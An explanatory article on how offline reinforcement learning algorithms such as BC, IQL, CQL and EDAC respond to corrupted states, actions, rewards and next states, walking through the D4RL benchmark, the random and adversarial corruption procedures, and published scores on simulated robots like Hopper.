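# How offline reinforcement learning algorithms respond to corrupted states, actions, rewards and transitions

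## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what can go wrong with its data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed log of actions that people or other systems took in the past and the rewards that followed. This is useful when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives the example of medicine. It would be unacceptable to let a partly trained program treat patients, but the treatment histories of past patients already exist.

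Offline reinforcement learning depends on logged data, and real logs contain errors. Sensors produce noisy readings, and people make mistakes when they enter or label data. Some errors are deliberate. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of annotators who rate a chatbot's answers and may, by accident or on purpose, give high rewards to harmful ones.

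### States, actions and rewards

Much of the research on corrupted data uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a documentation page from a standard library of simulated tasks, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The goal is to hop forwards by applying torque at the three hinges. At each time step, the program receives the state s, a list of 11 numbers for the robot's posture and speed, and chooses an action a, which consists of three torques between −1 and 1 (these numbers come from Gym's *Hopper*, the page for an older version of the library). The simulator then returns a reward r and the next state s'.

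With Gymnasium's default settings, Hopper's reward at each step is 1 point if the robot is still upright, plus its forward speed, minus a very small penalty for effort. An episode ends when the robot falls, which under these settings usually means a torso height of 0.7 or less, or a tilt of more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise, the episode runs for 1,000 steps.

Each step yields one record, a transition (s, a, r, s'). An offline dataset for a robot like this holds between 100,000 and two million transitions. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state; here it is a neural network. Its quality is its expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Yang and colleagues use 0.99, which multiplies a reward 100 steps away by about 0.37.

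### The value target

Most offline algorithms estimate that return with two functions. V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than what the policy would do on average.

A good Hopper policy earns a little over 3 points per step. A Hopper in mid-stride therefore has a value of about 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300, while one that is toppling over has a value close to zero.

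Datasets don't list these values, so the algorithm has to estimate them from single steps. Temporal-difference learning does this with a recursion in which Q(s, a) equals the average of r + γV(s') over possible next states. For each record it takes, the algorithm uses its current estimate of V to compute r + γV(s'), called the value target, and moves Q(s, a) a little towards it. For the Hopper in mid-stride, the target is 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300, which equals the current estimate, so Q(s, a) does not change.

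Two of the four recorded elements, r and s', enter the target directly, but errors in them can change it by very different amounts. If a reward of 3 is logged as 0, the target falls by 3. If the s' of a healthy hop is replaced with a posture whose value under V is 100, the target falls from 300 to 102. An error in s or a doesn't change the target but assigns it to the wrong state-action pair.

The error then spreads backward along the trajectory, because a wrong Q(s, a) distorts V(s), which is part of the target for the preceding step. An isolated error shrinks by a factor of γ at each step, so with γ = 0.99, about half of it remains 69 steps earlier. An error that recurs in every target accumulates, approaching 1 / (1 − γ) times its size, or 100 times for the same γ.

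*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main benchmark, describes a benefit of passing value backwards, called stitching. Suppose the data contain one trajectory from A to B and another from B to C. An algorithm that passes value backwards can assemble a route from A to C that nobody took, because the value of reaching C passes through B into the first trajectory. False values spread through the same process, so a better design can't be expected to remove that problem while keeping the benefit.

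### Actions that nobody tried

Offline learning is difficult even when every record is accurate. To outperform the logged behavior, the policy has to act differently from it, and the target has to reflect those different actions. Ordinary Q-learning therefore uses the action with the highest estimated value in the target, r + γ max Q(s', a'). Actor-critic methods, which train a policy network alongside the Q function, use the action the current policy would choose. In both cases, the Q function must estimate the value of torques that may appear nowhere in the data near that posture.

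Such a number is an extrapolation, and maximising over extrapolations selects the ones that are too high. Suppose ten candidate actions are all truly worth 300, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest estimate will average about 331. If every target includes that surplus of 31, the recursion increases it to about 3,000, ten times the true value.

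In online learning, the robot would try the overrated torque and fall, and the new record would lower the estimate. Offline learning collects no new records, and Levine and colleagues explain that the errors therefore accumulate over training. They reproduce a 2019 experiment in which soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong online algorithm, learned offline to control HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. The policy's return rose at first and then fell sharply as training continued, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the drop.

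Fu and colleagues report a similarly large gap for Hopper. SAC reached a return of 3,234.3 with access to the simulator, but only 5.7 when trained offline on a million transitions from a mediocre policy. Imitating those transitions gave 923.5.

Offline algorithms therefore either keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or lower the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. This is prudent when the data are accurate, but Yang and colleagues point out that staying close to corrupted data can itself make the policy worse.

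Corruption can also introduce unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues observe that during training the Q function is evaluated only at states from the dataset, so only the actions can be unfamiliar. This no longer protects the algorithm when the data are corrupted, because an altered next state s' may be a posture that no Hopper has ever been in. V(s') is then an extrapolation too, even for algorithms that never evaluate an untried action.

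### What each family of algorithms reads

**Behaviour cloning (BC)** trains a network to output the recorded a when it receives the recorded s. Training never uses r or s', so corrupting them has no effect. In Yang and colleagues' results, on a scale where an expert gets 100, BC scores 19.5 on Hopper with either corrupted rewards or corrupted next states, whether the corruption is random or adversarial. However, BC copies bad hops as well as good ones. It is also fragile over long episodes, because one odd action can lead to a posture that the log does not cover, where the next action is likely to be odd too. Levine and colleagues cite a bound for this problem: even if every recorded action is optimal, an error rate of ε can lead to on the order of H²ε mistakes over H steps. For 1,000 steps and one error in 10,000, that is about 100 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

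**Weighted imitation** also copies recorded actions, but gives more weight to the better ones. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and sparse Q-learning (SQL) are examples. They use all four elements to fit Q and V, then train the policy on the recorded pairs (s, a) with weights that depend on the advantage. Rewards and next states affect the policy only through those weights. The target for Q uses a V fitted to recorded actions, so these methods never need to estimate the value of an action that isn't in the data.

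Conservative Q-learning (CQL) uses **pessimistic values**, and it also learns from s, a, r and s'. During training it lowers Q for actions that the policy favours and raises Q for actions in the data, so its errors tend to be underestimates. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the aim of such methods as a lower bound on the true value. CQL's policy moves towards actions with high Q-values rather than copying the log.

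**Pessimistic ensembles** train several Q functions in parallel and lower an action's estimated value where they disagree. Corruption studies often include two of them, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) and MSG (model standard-deviation gradients). Both use all four elements (s, a, r and s') to fit the Q functions, but the policy update takes only states from the log. The policy proposes its own actions for those states and shifts towards the ones with the highest Q. Levine and colleagues' pseudocode for a generic actor-critic includes the comment "do not use actions in the buffer!" at this step. The recorded a, r and s' therefore affect the policy only through the Q functions, and if those are wrong, little else constrains it.

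**Sequence models** do not use Q or V. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, the decision transformer. It takes the last few steps of a trajectory as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions, and predicts the next action with the kind of network used in GPT language models. A return-to-go is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. At test time the user supplies a high return-to-go, and the model produces actions like those that accompanied high returns in the data.

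The decision transformer therefore takes s and a directly as inputs but uses r only in sums, so one false reward at step 500 makes the return-to-go wrong at that step and every earlier one. It has no separate s', because the next state of one step in a stored trajectory is the state of the following step. Corrupting one corrupts the other, which is why Xu and colleagues corrupt three elements while Yang and colleagues corrupt four. So BC is immune to false next states when the data is stored as separate transitions, but not when it is stored as trajectories.

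### D4RL and the normalised score

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulators by Fu and colleagues. They chose simulation as a compromise, because researchers can test a learned policy simply by running it in the simulator. To judge a policy learned from a real log, researchers must either run it in the real world, which is hard to standardise, or estimate its return from data that another policy collected, which Fu and colleagues considered not yet reliable enough.

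Medium-replay and medium-expert datasets matter most for work on corruption. To make medium-replay data, Fu and colleagues trained SAC online until it performed moderately well and kept every transition from training, including early falls. For Hopper this gave 200,920 transitions in the original release. Medium-expert datasets contain 2 million transitions, half from expert behaviour and half from mediocre behaviour. Their quality is much higher. On Hopper, BC reached a return of 3,621 when trained on medium-expert data and 364 when trained on medium-replay data. Yang and colleagues use medium-replay data for their main tests because they consider data from an agent still in training more like a real log.

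Returns differ in size from robot to robot, so D4RL rescales them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

For Hopper, the expert return is SAC's 3,234.3, and the random return works out to about −20. BC's return of 923.5 on the mediocre policy's data therefore becomes a score of 100 × 943.5 / 3,254.3 = 29.0. One point equals the return the expert earns in about ten steps. The scale has no upper limit, so BC's return of 3,621 becomes 111.9. The same formula is still in use, for instance in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026).

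Corruption experiments start from one of these clean datasets. Researchers alter a share of the records, usually 30%, train a policy on the result, and test it in the ordinary simulator, with true states and physics. Yang and colleagues run each trained policy for 10 episodes and average over four random seeds. Because the test is clean, any drop in score reflects damage done in training. Researchers study faulty state readings at test time as a separate problem.

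Researchers with a simulator can try many settings of an algorithm, run each resulting policy and keep the settings that score best, which isn't possible in practice. Fu and colleagues warn that this selection makes results look better than a user with only logged data could expect, and they set aside separate tasks for tuning to limit the effect.

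## How do researchers corrupt a dataset?

Most experiments follow a procedure that Yang and colleagues published alongside their comparison of algorithms. Its two settings are the corruption rate c, which is the share of transitions to alter, and the corruption scale ε, which limits how large each alteration can be. The main experiments use c = 0.3 and ε = 1, and each alters only one component (state, action, reward or next state).

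Later papers have kept the formulas and the default values. The tests in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) start from the same two numbers and then vary each one. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, extend the method to policies that keep learning online after offline training. They corrupt each new record as the program stores it, while the robot keeps acting on accurate observations. Any quirk of the original method therefore affects much of the later evidence.

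### Random corruption

For random corruption, Yang and colleagues use these formulas:

- state: ŝ = s + λ · std(s)
- action: â = a + λ · std(a)
- next state: ŝ' = s' + λ · std(s')
- reward: r̂ drawn from Uniform[−30ε, 30ε]

Here std is the standard deviation of each dimension over the whole dataset, and λ is a separate draw from Uniform[−ε, ε] for each dimension. The scaling is necessary because a state combines quantities with very different scales. In Hopper, torso height has a standard deviation of 0.18 metres and the angular velocity of the foot joint has one of 5.1 radians per second, according to the Hugging Face model page *Decision Transformer model trained on medium-replay trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper*. Noise of the same absolute size would badly distort the height but barely affect the angular velocity.

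With ε = 1, one standard deviation is the largest possible shift. The average shift is half that.

Rewards are corrupted differently, because the new number completely replaces the true reward. Yang and colleagues chose the factor of 30 because they noticed that offline algorithms tend to cope with small random errors in rewards but fail when the errors are large. A good Hopper step earns about 3 points, while a corrupted reward has an average size of 15 and is as likely to be negative as positive.

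So the researchers chose the size of the reward noise partly for its effect. They made the opposite adjustment for AntMaze, a set of tasks where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Algorithms were more sensitive to noise there, so the researchers lowered the corruption rate to 0.2 and the scale for states and next states to 0.3, but kept the scale at 1.0 for actions and 30 for rewards. Adjusting the noise this way is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since a test that every method passes or every method fails doesn't show which is better. But it makes comparisons between components harder to interpret, because there is no natural way to equate one standard deviation of torso height with 30 points of reward.

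### Adversarial corruption

Random noise can make a record look better or worse. Adversarial corruption instead searches for a harmful alteration, using the value estimates of an agent that has already learned from the clean data. For states, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train an EDAC agent, one of the pessimistic ensembles, on the clean dataset. Call its policy π_p and the average of its Q functions Q_p.
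2. Pick a share c of the transitions at random.
3. For each one, create a vector z with one entry per state dimension, each between −ε and ε, and set ŝ = s + z · std(s).
4. Work out how Q_p(ŝ, a) changes with each entry of z, and move z downhill with a step size of 0.01.
5. If an entry has gone beyond −ε or ε, set it back to that limit.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been 100 updates, then store ŝ in place of s.

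This is projected gradient descent, and the projection is the clipping in step 5, which keeps ŝ inside a box around the true state. Suppose Q_p drops by 10 points for each standard deviation of lost height. Each update then moves the height entry of z by 0.1, so it reaches the edge of the box within 20 updates and stays there. If Q_p drops by only 0.1 points per standard deviation, 100 updates move the entry by 0.1. The attack therefore makes its largest changes in the dimensions that most affect Q_p.

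For actions, the same search lowers Q_p(s, â). For next states, it lowers Q_p(ŝ', π_p(ŝ')), the estimated value of following the pretrained policy from the altered state. Rewards need no search because the attack sets r̂ = −ε · r.

An attack on the action replaces it with an action â that has a low Q_p(s, â), but leaves r and s' as they were after the original action. The record then pairs a bad action with a good outcome, so training raises the bad action's value. An attack on the state has a similar effect, because the record then shows an action succeeding in a state where it would have done badly. An attack on the next state has the opposite effect, because it lowers the value target and makes a good action look bad.

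This adversarial attack is also weaker than the worst case. The search picks the direction of each change, but the records are chosen at random rather than for their importance. The attacker also targets the pretrained agent's Q function, which may differ from that of the algorithm under test. However, the attacker needs access to the whole clean dataset. Xu and colleagues use the same procedure but pretrain an IQL agent instead of an EDAC agent, so two adversarial datasets with the same c and ε can contain different changes.

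### One Hopper transition, corrupted each way

The example below uses a Hopper whose posture and speed match the averages that Hugging Face lists. Its torso is 1.23 metres high and it moves forwards at 1.37 metres per second, so its reward for the step is about 1 + 1.37 = 2.37 points. The torques are invented, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.5. The random column shows one possible set of draws. The adversarial column assumes that Q_p falls when the torso is lower, leans further or moves more slowly, and that the search reaches the edge of the box. In a single-component experiment, only one of the state, action, reward and next state would change.

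| Component | Recorded | Random, ε = 1 | Adversarial, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: torso height (m) | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| State: torso tilt (rad) | −0.044 | −0.095 | −0.107 |
| State: forward speed (m/s) | 1.37 | 1.89 | 0.32 |
| Action: three torques | 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, −0.50, 0.55 | 0.00, −0.70, 0.60 |
| Reward | 2.37 | −18 | −2.37 |
| Next state: torso height (m) | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

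None of the altered heights or tilts would count as a fall. From this average posture, the torso would have to drop by three standard deviations to reach the 0.7-metre limit. Each false number looks ordinary by itself, but the noise doesn't preserve the way posture and speed normally vary together, so the combination may be one a real Hopper would never produce.

However, the noise is much larger than the movement in a single step. By default, Gymnasium leaves 0.008 seconds between actions. Even at a vertical speed of 1.16 metres per second, one standard deviation in these data, the torso rises or falls by only about 9 millimetres in that time. Random corruption of s' shifts the torso's recorded height by 88 millimetres on average, nearly ten times as far. A modest error in posture can therefore greatly distort the recorded effect of an action.

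In the reward row, the adversarial change is only 4.7 points, while a random draw changes this reward by 15 points on average. About 46% of random draws would be lower than the adversarial value of −2.37. Random and adversarial corruption with the same ε can therefore change a record by different amounts, although adversarial corruption lowers scores more on average.

Unlike random corruption, adversarial corruption introduces systematic errors. With c = 0.3, random replacement reduces the average recorded reward for any state and action to 0.7 times its true value, because the replacements average zero. Reversing the sign reduces it to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so with unlimited data, neither attack should stop an algorithm that learns the average of its targets from finding that policy. The harm comes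 from limited data and from how the algorithm handles noisy targets. Under the adversarial formula, the multiplier is 1 − c(1 + ε), so doubling ε to 2 at c = 0.3 leaves only 0.1 of the true reward, and raising c above 0.5 at ε = 1 reverses the sign of the average.

### Corrupting everything at once

Yang and colleagues also test a mixed attack. They corrupt the states in a random share c of the transitions, then make a new draw of the same size for the actions, another for the rewards and another for the next states. A transition stays intact only if none of the four draws selects it, which happens with probability (1 − c)⁴. Their mixed experiments set c to 0.1 and 0.2, which alters about 34% and 59% of the transitions.

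*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) corrupts all four components at c = 0.3 and ε = 1. If the components are drawn independently, this alters about 76% of the transitions (1 − 0.7⁴). About 41% of transitions have exactly one corrupted component, 26% have two, 8% have three and fewer than 1% have four. A rate of 0.3 is therefore a far harsher test when applied to all four components than when applied to one.

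### Separate transitions or whole trajectories

When researchers split a logged episode into transitions, each state appears twice, as the next state (s') in one record and the current state (s) in the following one. Yang and colleagues corrupt these copies independently. Xu and colleagues corrupt the trajectory before splitting it, so both copies contain the same error and there are three components to corrupt (states, actions and rewards) instead of four.

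The share of transitions that a given corruption rate affects depends on how the dataset stores states. If 30% of the states in a trajectory are corrupted, about 51% of the transitions cut from it contain at least one corrupted state, because each transition contains two. If the dataset stores each transition's state and next state separately, corrupting 30% of the states affects only 30% of the transitions. Xu and colleagues' mixed experiments corrupt states, actions and rewards, each at a rate of 0.3, so about 66% of the logged steps contain an error. About 76% of the transitions cut from those steps contain an error, the same share as when states, actions, rewards and next states are stored separately and all four are corrupted at that rate.

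When transitions are stored separately, a false next state ŝ' appears only in the s' position. No record starts from ŝ', so V(ŝ') is an extrapolation. In a corrupted trajectory, ŝ' is also the start of the next record, together with the action and reward that really followed. V therefore gets some training at ŝ' and may assign it about the same value as the true state. This suggests that corrupting next states could be more harmful when transitions are stored separately, even with identical noise.

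However, separate storage is an imperfect model of damaged data, because when only next states are corrupted, the true version of nearly every one survives as the state s in the following record. Anyone who had kept the records in order could find and repair the mismatches. Trajectory storage keeps only one copy of each state, so this repair isn't possible.

Yang and colleagues corrupt each component alone to show which one an algorithm is most sensitive to. They also note that temporal-difference algorithms commonly load separate (s, a, r, s') records into memory, where a fault or an intruder could change any of the four components. Errors can also arise when a system writes, transmits or processes the data. They add that the design matches ε-contamination, a model from theoretical work that allows arbitrary changes to whole records, where ε is the share of records altered.

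This is a good argument for comparing components, but it is less convincing as a description of everyday faults. When a sensor gives a bad reading, the error normally enters the log once and then appears in both copies, as it does with trajectory storage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not cover datasets that don't save next states explicitly, and leave the dependence between states and next states to future research. Both designs also draw new noise for every altered record, whereas a badly calibrated sensor might be wrong by the same amount for an entire episode.

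*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later adopted trajectory storage for a method that tries to restore corrupted data before training. The paper tests the method on data with corrupted states only and on data with noise in states, actions and rewards together, which it calls "full-element" corruption.

Some studies use "corruption" to mean a change in how the data is collected. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of the usual actions with uniformly random ones during collection. If the simulator carries out those actions, as this change implies, the recorded rewards and next states are their real consequences. The dataset then contains more bad decisions but describes them correctly, so an algorithm that learns values can use them to find out what to avoid. In Yang and colleagues' datasets, by contrast, a false action is recorded with the results of a different action.

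## Which algorithms lose the most?

Of the standard algorithms, the two pessimistic ensembles, EDAC and MSG, lose the largest share of their clean-data performance, and behaviour cloning (BC) loses the smallest. These results come from Yang and colleagues, who trained six algorithms on medium-replay data for three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), corrupting one component at a time with c = 0.3 and ε = 1. The table shows averages over all 12 combinations of the four components and three robots.

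| Algorithm | Score, random | Loss, random | Score, adversarial | Loss, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| SQL | 33.8 | 45.0% | 25.8 | 57.5% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |

The loss is the percentage by which an algorithm falls short of its own clean-data score, averaged over the 12 settings. BC's losses can be checked by hand because it doesn't use rewards or next states. Its scores with those components corrupted are therefore its clean scores, which are 35.8 on HalfCheetah, 16.0 on Walker2d and 19.5 on Hopper. Comparing its other scores with these gives losses of 0.4% and 13.4%, as in the table.

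The check also shows that BC's average loss of 0.4% makes it look a little more robust than it is. Half of the 12 losses are zero by design, and some of the other changes cancel out. With random noise in the states, BC's Walker2d score fell by 40%, from 16.0 to 9.6. With random noise in the actions, its Hopper score rose by 17%, from 19.5 to 22.8, probably by chance. Under adversarial corruption, BC's average loss is about 27% if only corrupted states and actions are counted.

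### A small loss is not a high score

BC and EDAC have almost the same average score under random corruption, although BC lost almost nothing and EDAC lost two-thirds. BC's score had little room to fall, since its clean average is about 24. EDAC's clean average must have been around 75, judging by its corrupted score and percentage loss.

EDAC's scores also vary far more than BC's. EDAC scored below 5 in eight of the 12 settings and above 80 in two, both with corrupted actions. Its lowest Hopper score, 0.8, corresponds to a return of about 6 points, which an expert earns in two steps. BC's scores all lie between 9.6 and 36.2. BC is therefore the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which part of a log is faulty, though it will probably produce a mediocre policy.

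IQL had the highest average of the six. It lost a far larger percentage of its score than BC, but it started from a clean score somewhere above 60 and still scored about 20 points higher than BC under random corruption. Yang and colleagues also tested two algorithms that are not in the table, the decision transformer and Robust IQL, their own modification of IQL. Both had higher averages than IQL.

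IQL's lead under adversarial corruption comes entirely from HalfCheetah, where IQL averaged 32.4 and CQL about zero. On Walker2d and Hopper together, CQL averaged 40.0 and IQL 33.5. With only three robots, the ranking can depend on which ones are tested.

### Different amounts of corruption

The ensembles also fail at corruption rates below 30%. Yang and colleagues varied the rate of random corruption from 0 to 50% on Walker2d. EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive when 10% of the records had noise in their states, rewards or next states. This sweep covers only one robot and random noise.

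They also doubled the corruption scale to ε = 2 on Walker2d and Hopper. The table compares the averages for these two robots at ε = 1 and ε = 2.

| Algorithm | Random, ε = 1 | Random, ε = 2 | Adversarial, ε = 1 | Adversarial, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 17.9 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| EDAC | 24.1 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 8.0 |
| MSG | 16.6 | 14.8 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| CQL | 41.9 | 22.2 | 40.0 | 23.6 |
| SQL | 35.1 | 25.9 | 28.6 | 8.7 |
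| IQL | 47.6 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 20.8 |

Doubling the random noise barely changed IQL's average but nearly halved CQL's. A comparison at ε = 1 alone would therefore understate IQL's advantage under random noise. Adversarial corruption at ε = 2 sharply lowered IQL's average, leaving it slightly below CQL's. On these two robots, EDAC, MSG and SQL all scored below BC, which ignores rewards and imitates the logged actions.

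Corrupting all four components of the same dataset changes the algorithms' ranking again. Yang and colleagues corrupted each component at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and found that CQL nearly matched IQL. SQL did reasonably well at 0.1 but failed at 0.2, and EDAC and MSG did badly at both rates.

Yang, Wang and colleagues, a separate group whose first author is also called Rui Yang, raised the corruption rate to 0.3 per component. On the same three robots, the average scores across random and adversarial corruption were 18.3 for IQL, 16.0 for BC, 7.5 for MSG, 4.7 for CQL and 0.7 for EDAC. IQL's lead over BC had shrunk to 2.3 points, and CQL, which had nearly matched IQL at the lower rate, was now well below BC.

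### Better data

On medium-expert data, half of which comes from an expert, copying the log is a much stronger strategy. Yang and colleagues repeated the random-corruption experiment on these datasets:

| Algorithm | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 23.7 | 69.3 |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 19.4 |
| MSG | 17.0 | 7.6 |
| CQL | 35.5 | 64.2 |
| SQL | 33.8 | 70.3 |
| IQL | 43.6 | 81.5 |

BC nearly tripled its score, overtaking CQL and almost matching SQL. IQL remained first, about 18% above BC. The ensembles scored lower than on medium-replay data, although the policy that collected the data was much better.

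Yang and colleagues do not list clean medium-expert scores alongside these results, so the losses can't be calculated for most algorithms. BC is again the exception, because its scores with corrupted rewards or next states can serve as its clean scores. Its average loss is about 1%.

IQL does not outperform BC on every dataset. Xu and colleagues tested BC and CQL on Kitchen, where a simulated robot arm operates kitchen equipment, and on Adroit, where a simulated hand opens a door, uses a hammer or moves an object. The Adroit data were a 1% sample of expert behaviour, with 10,000 transitions per task. Liu and colleagues later ran IQL on the same six tasks. With 30% of the states randomly corrupted, BC averaged about 37 and IQL about 31. BC's lead came mainly from two Adroit tasks, door and hammer. On Kitchen, IQL was well ahead on one task and slightly behind on the other two.

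CQL averaged about 2 on these tasks. It scored almost zero on Adroit whichever component Xu and colleagues corrupted, so it may fail on samples this small even when they are clean.

### AntMaze

The AntMaze robot earns a reward only if it reaches the goal. Yang and colleagues used two medium and two large mazes. They corrupted the data at random, at a reduced rate of 0.2, with a smaller scale of 0.3 for states and next states.

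BC, EDAC and the decision transformer scored 0.0 in all 16 combinations of maze and corrupted component. CQL averaged 5.2 and IQL 19.4. IQL averaged 29.7 in the medium mazes and 9.1 in the large ones, and most of its score came from runs with corrupted actions.

BC scored zero on AntMaze even when only rewards or next states were corrupted. It uses neither, so this is equivalent to training it on clean data and shows that BC could not solve these mazes even without corruption. EDAC and the decision transformer do use rewards, and without clean scores there is no way to tell how much of their failure was due to corruption. AntMaze therefore supports IQL as the best choice of the five but provides little evidence about which algorithm loses the most.

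The ranking of newer algorithms also depends on the task and the amount of corruption. *Drift Q-Learning* compares several on OGBench, a newer collection of benchmark tasks, using datasets in which 20% to 40% of the actions are random. The paper's method, DriftQL, performed best at every corruption level on a task with a cube. In a large AntMaze, ReBRAC did better than DriftQL at the milder levels, but DriftQL did better when 40% of the actions were random.

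### What four seeds can show

Each score in Yang and colleagues' main comparison averages only four training runs, which often differ widely. For example, with random noise in Hopper's states, IQL scored 52.0 ± 16.6 and CQL 42.8 ± 7.0. If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, a 95% confidence interval for IQL's mean extends about 26 points on either side of 52. Four runs are too few to establish which algorithm is better in that setting.

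Averages over all 12 settings are much steadier, because chance errors partly cancel. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the overall average under random corruption is about 1.4 points for both IQL and CQL. IQL's lead of 8.1 points is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. The 1.7-point gap between CQL and SQL is about one standard error, and BC and EDAC are effectively tied.

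These calculations cover only the variation between runs of the same code, not the effect of how the researchers set up each algorithm. For example, the official version of IQL learns a normal distribution over actions. Yang and colleagues found that it generally did worse on corrupted data than a version that outputs a single action, so they used the single-action version in their main results. IQL's score of 43.6 comes from that version, and the official one would probably score lower.

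Yang and colleagues trained every algorithm for three million updates, and their learning curves show some algorithms getting much worse as training continues. Stopping earlier could also change the size of the losses and perhaps how the algorithms rank.

### Do other researchers get the same scores?

The tables for single-component corruption in Yang, Wang and colleagues' paper copy the scores for BC, EDAC, MSG, CQL and IQL exactly from the original comparison, including the ± figures, so they add no evidence about these algorithms. The group's results for corruption of all four components at once are new, and they support the finding that EDAC and MSG score below BC.

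IQL's scores held up fairly well in a re-run. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports three new runs per setting with the original code. With randomly corrupted states, IQL scored 21.0 on HalfCheetah, 24.7 on Walker2d and 58.4 on Hopper, compared with 21.4, 27.2 and 52.0 originally. The scores under adversarial corruption differed more, with 21.2 on Walker2d instead of 37.7. Because the code was the same, the re-run mostly tests whether the original scores were due to chance. It doesn't test how the algorithms rank, because the paper does not re-run the other standard ones.

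The ranking of IQL and CQL is less certain. Liu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original study, ran both on the full medium-replay datasets with four seeds. They stored the data as trajectories, so a corrupted state also appeared as the next state in the preceding transition.

| Corrupted components | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| States, random | 37.1 | 28.1 |
| States, adversarial | 43.6 | 36.8 |
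| States, actions and rewards, random | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| States, actions and rewards, adversarial | 0.3 | 41.0 |

CQL led by 7 to 9 points when only the states were corrupted, but its performance collapsed when actions and rewards were corrupted too. IQL's performance did not collapse in any of these tests, and that may matter more in practice than which algorithm scores highest under milder corruption.

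CQL's own scores also vary greatly between studies. Xu and colleagues, another group that overlaps with the original one, re-ran it on the full datasets with random corruption of a single component. For corrupted actions, where the storage format makes no difference, the two studies should nearly agree:

| Robot, random action corruption | CQL, Yang and colleagues | CQL, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
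| HalfCheetah | 19.9 ± 21.3 | 43.9 ± 0.4 |
| Walker2d | 62.7 ± 7.2 | 1.8 ± 3.6 |
| Hopper | 69.8 ± 4.5 | 29.8 ± 8.8 |

The Walker2d scores differ by 61 points, many times the spread within either study. Xu and colleagues trained for one million updates instead of three million, which they say is probably why Robust IQL scored lower in their tests. The shorter training may also explain part of CQL's lower scores on Walker2d and Hopper, but CQL scored higher on HalfCheetah with the shorter training.

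Differences of this size also occur without any corruption. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) compares published scores on clean D4RL data with re-runs under a single set of experimental conditions. In the re-runs on Hopper's medium-replay data, one algorithm scored 80.6 ± 15.2 instead of the published 94.7, and another scored 48.1 instead of 95.7. On medium-expert data, the second algorithm scored 23.4 instead of 101.5. A study that took its clean scores from another paper and its corrupted scores from its own runs could report a large loss that corruption did not cause.

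## Which part of the data is most damaging to corrupt?

On average, corrupting states and next states lowers scores the most, and corrupting actions lowers them the least. However, the order varies with the algorithm, the dataset and how much noise the researchers added to each component.

The table shows random-corruption scores from Yang and colleagues' main comparison, averaged over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper (medium-replay data, c = 0.3, ε = 1).

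| Algorithm | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 |
| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 |

EDAC scores about 1 when either states or next states are corrupted. When actions are corrupted, it scores 77.1, which is 14 points above IQL and close to EDAC's estimated clean average of 75. EDAC is therefore the best choice when only the actions in a log are known to be faulty, but one of the worst for any other fault.

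Across the five algorithms that use all four components, the average score is 12.3 with corrupted next states, 12.7 with corrupted states, 39.0 with corrupted rewards and 58.7 with corrupted actions. IQL and CQL score lowest with corrupted next states, while SQL, which learns in much the same way as IQL, scores lowest with corrupted states. CQL is the only one of the five that scores higher with corrupted rewards than with corrupted actions, and the 7-point gap is small enough to be chance.

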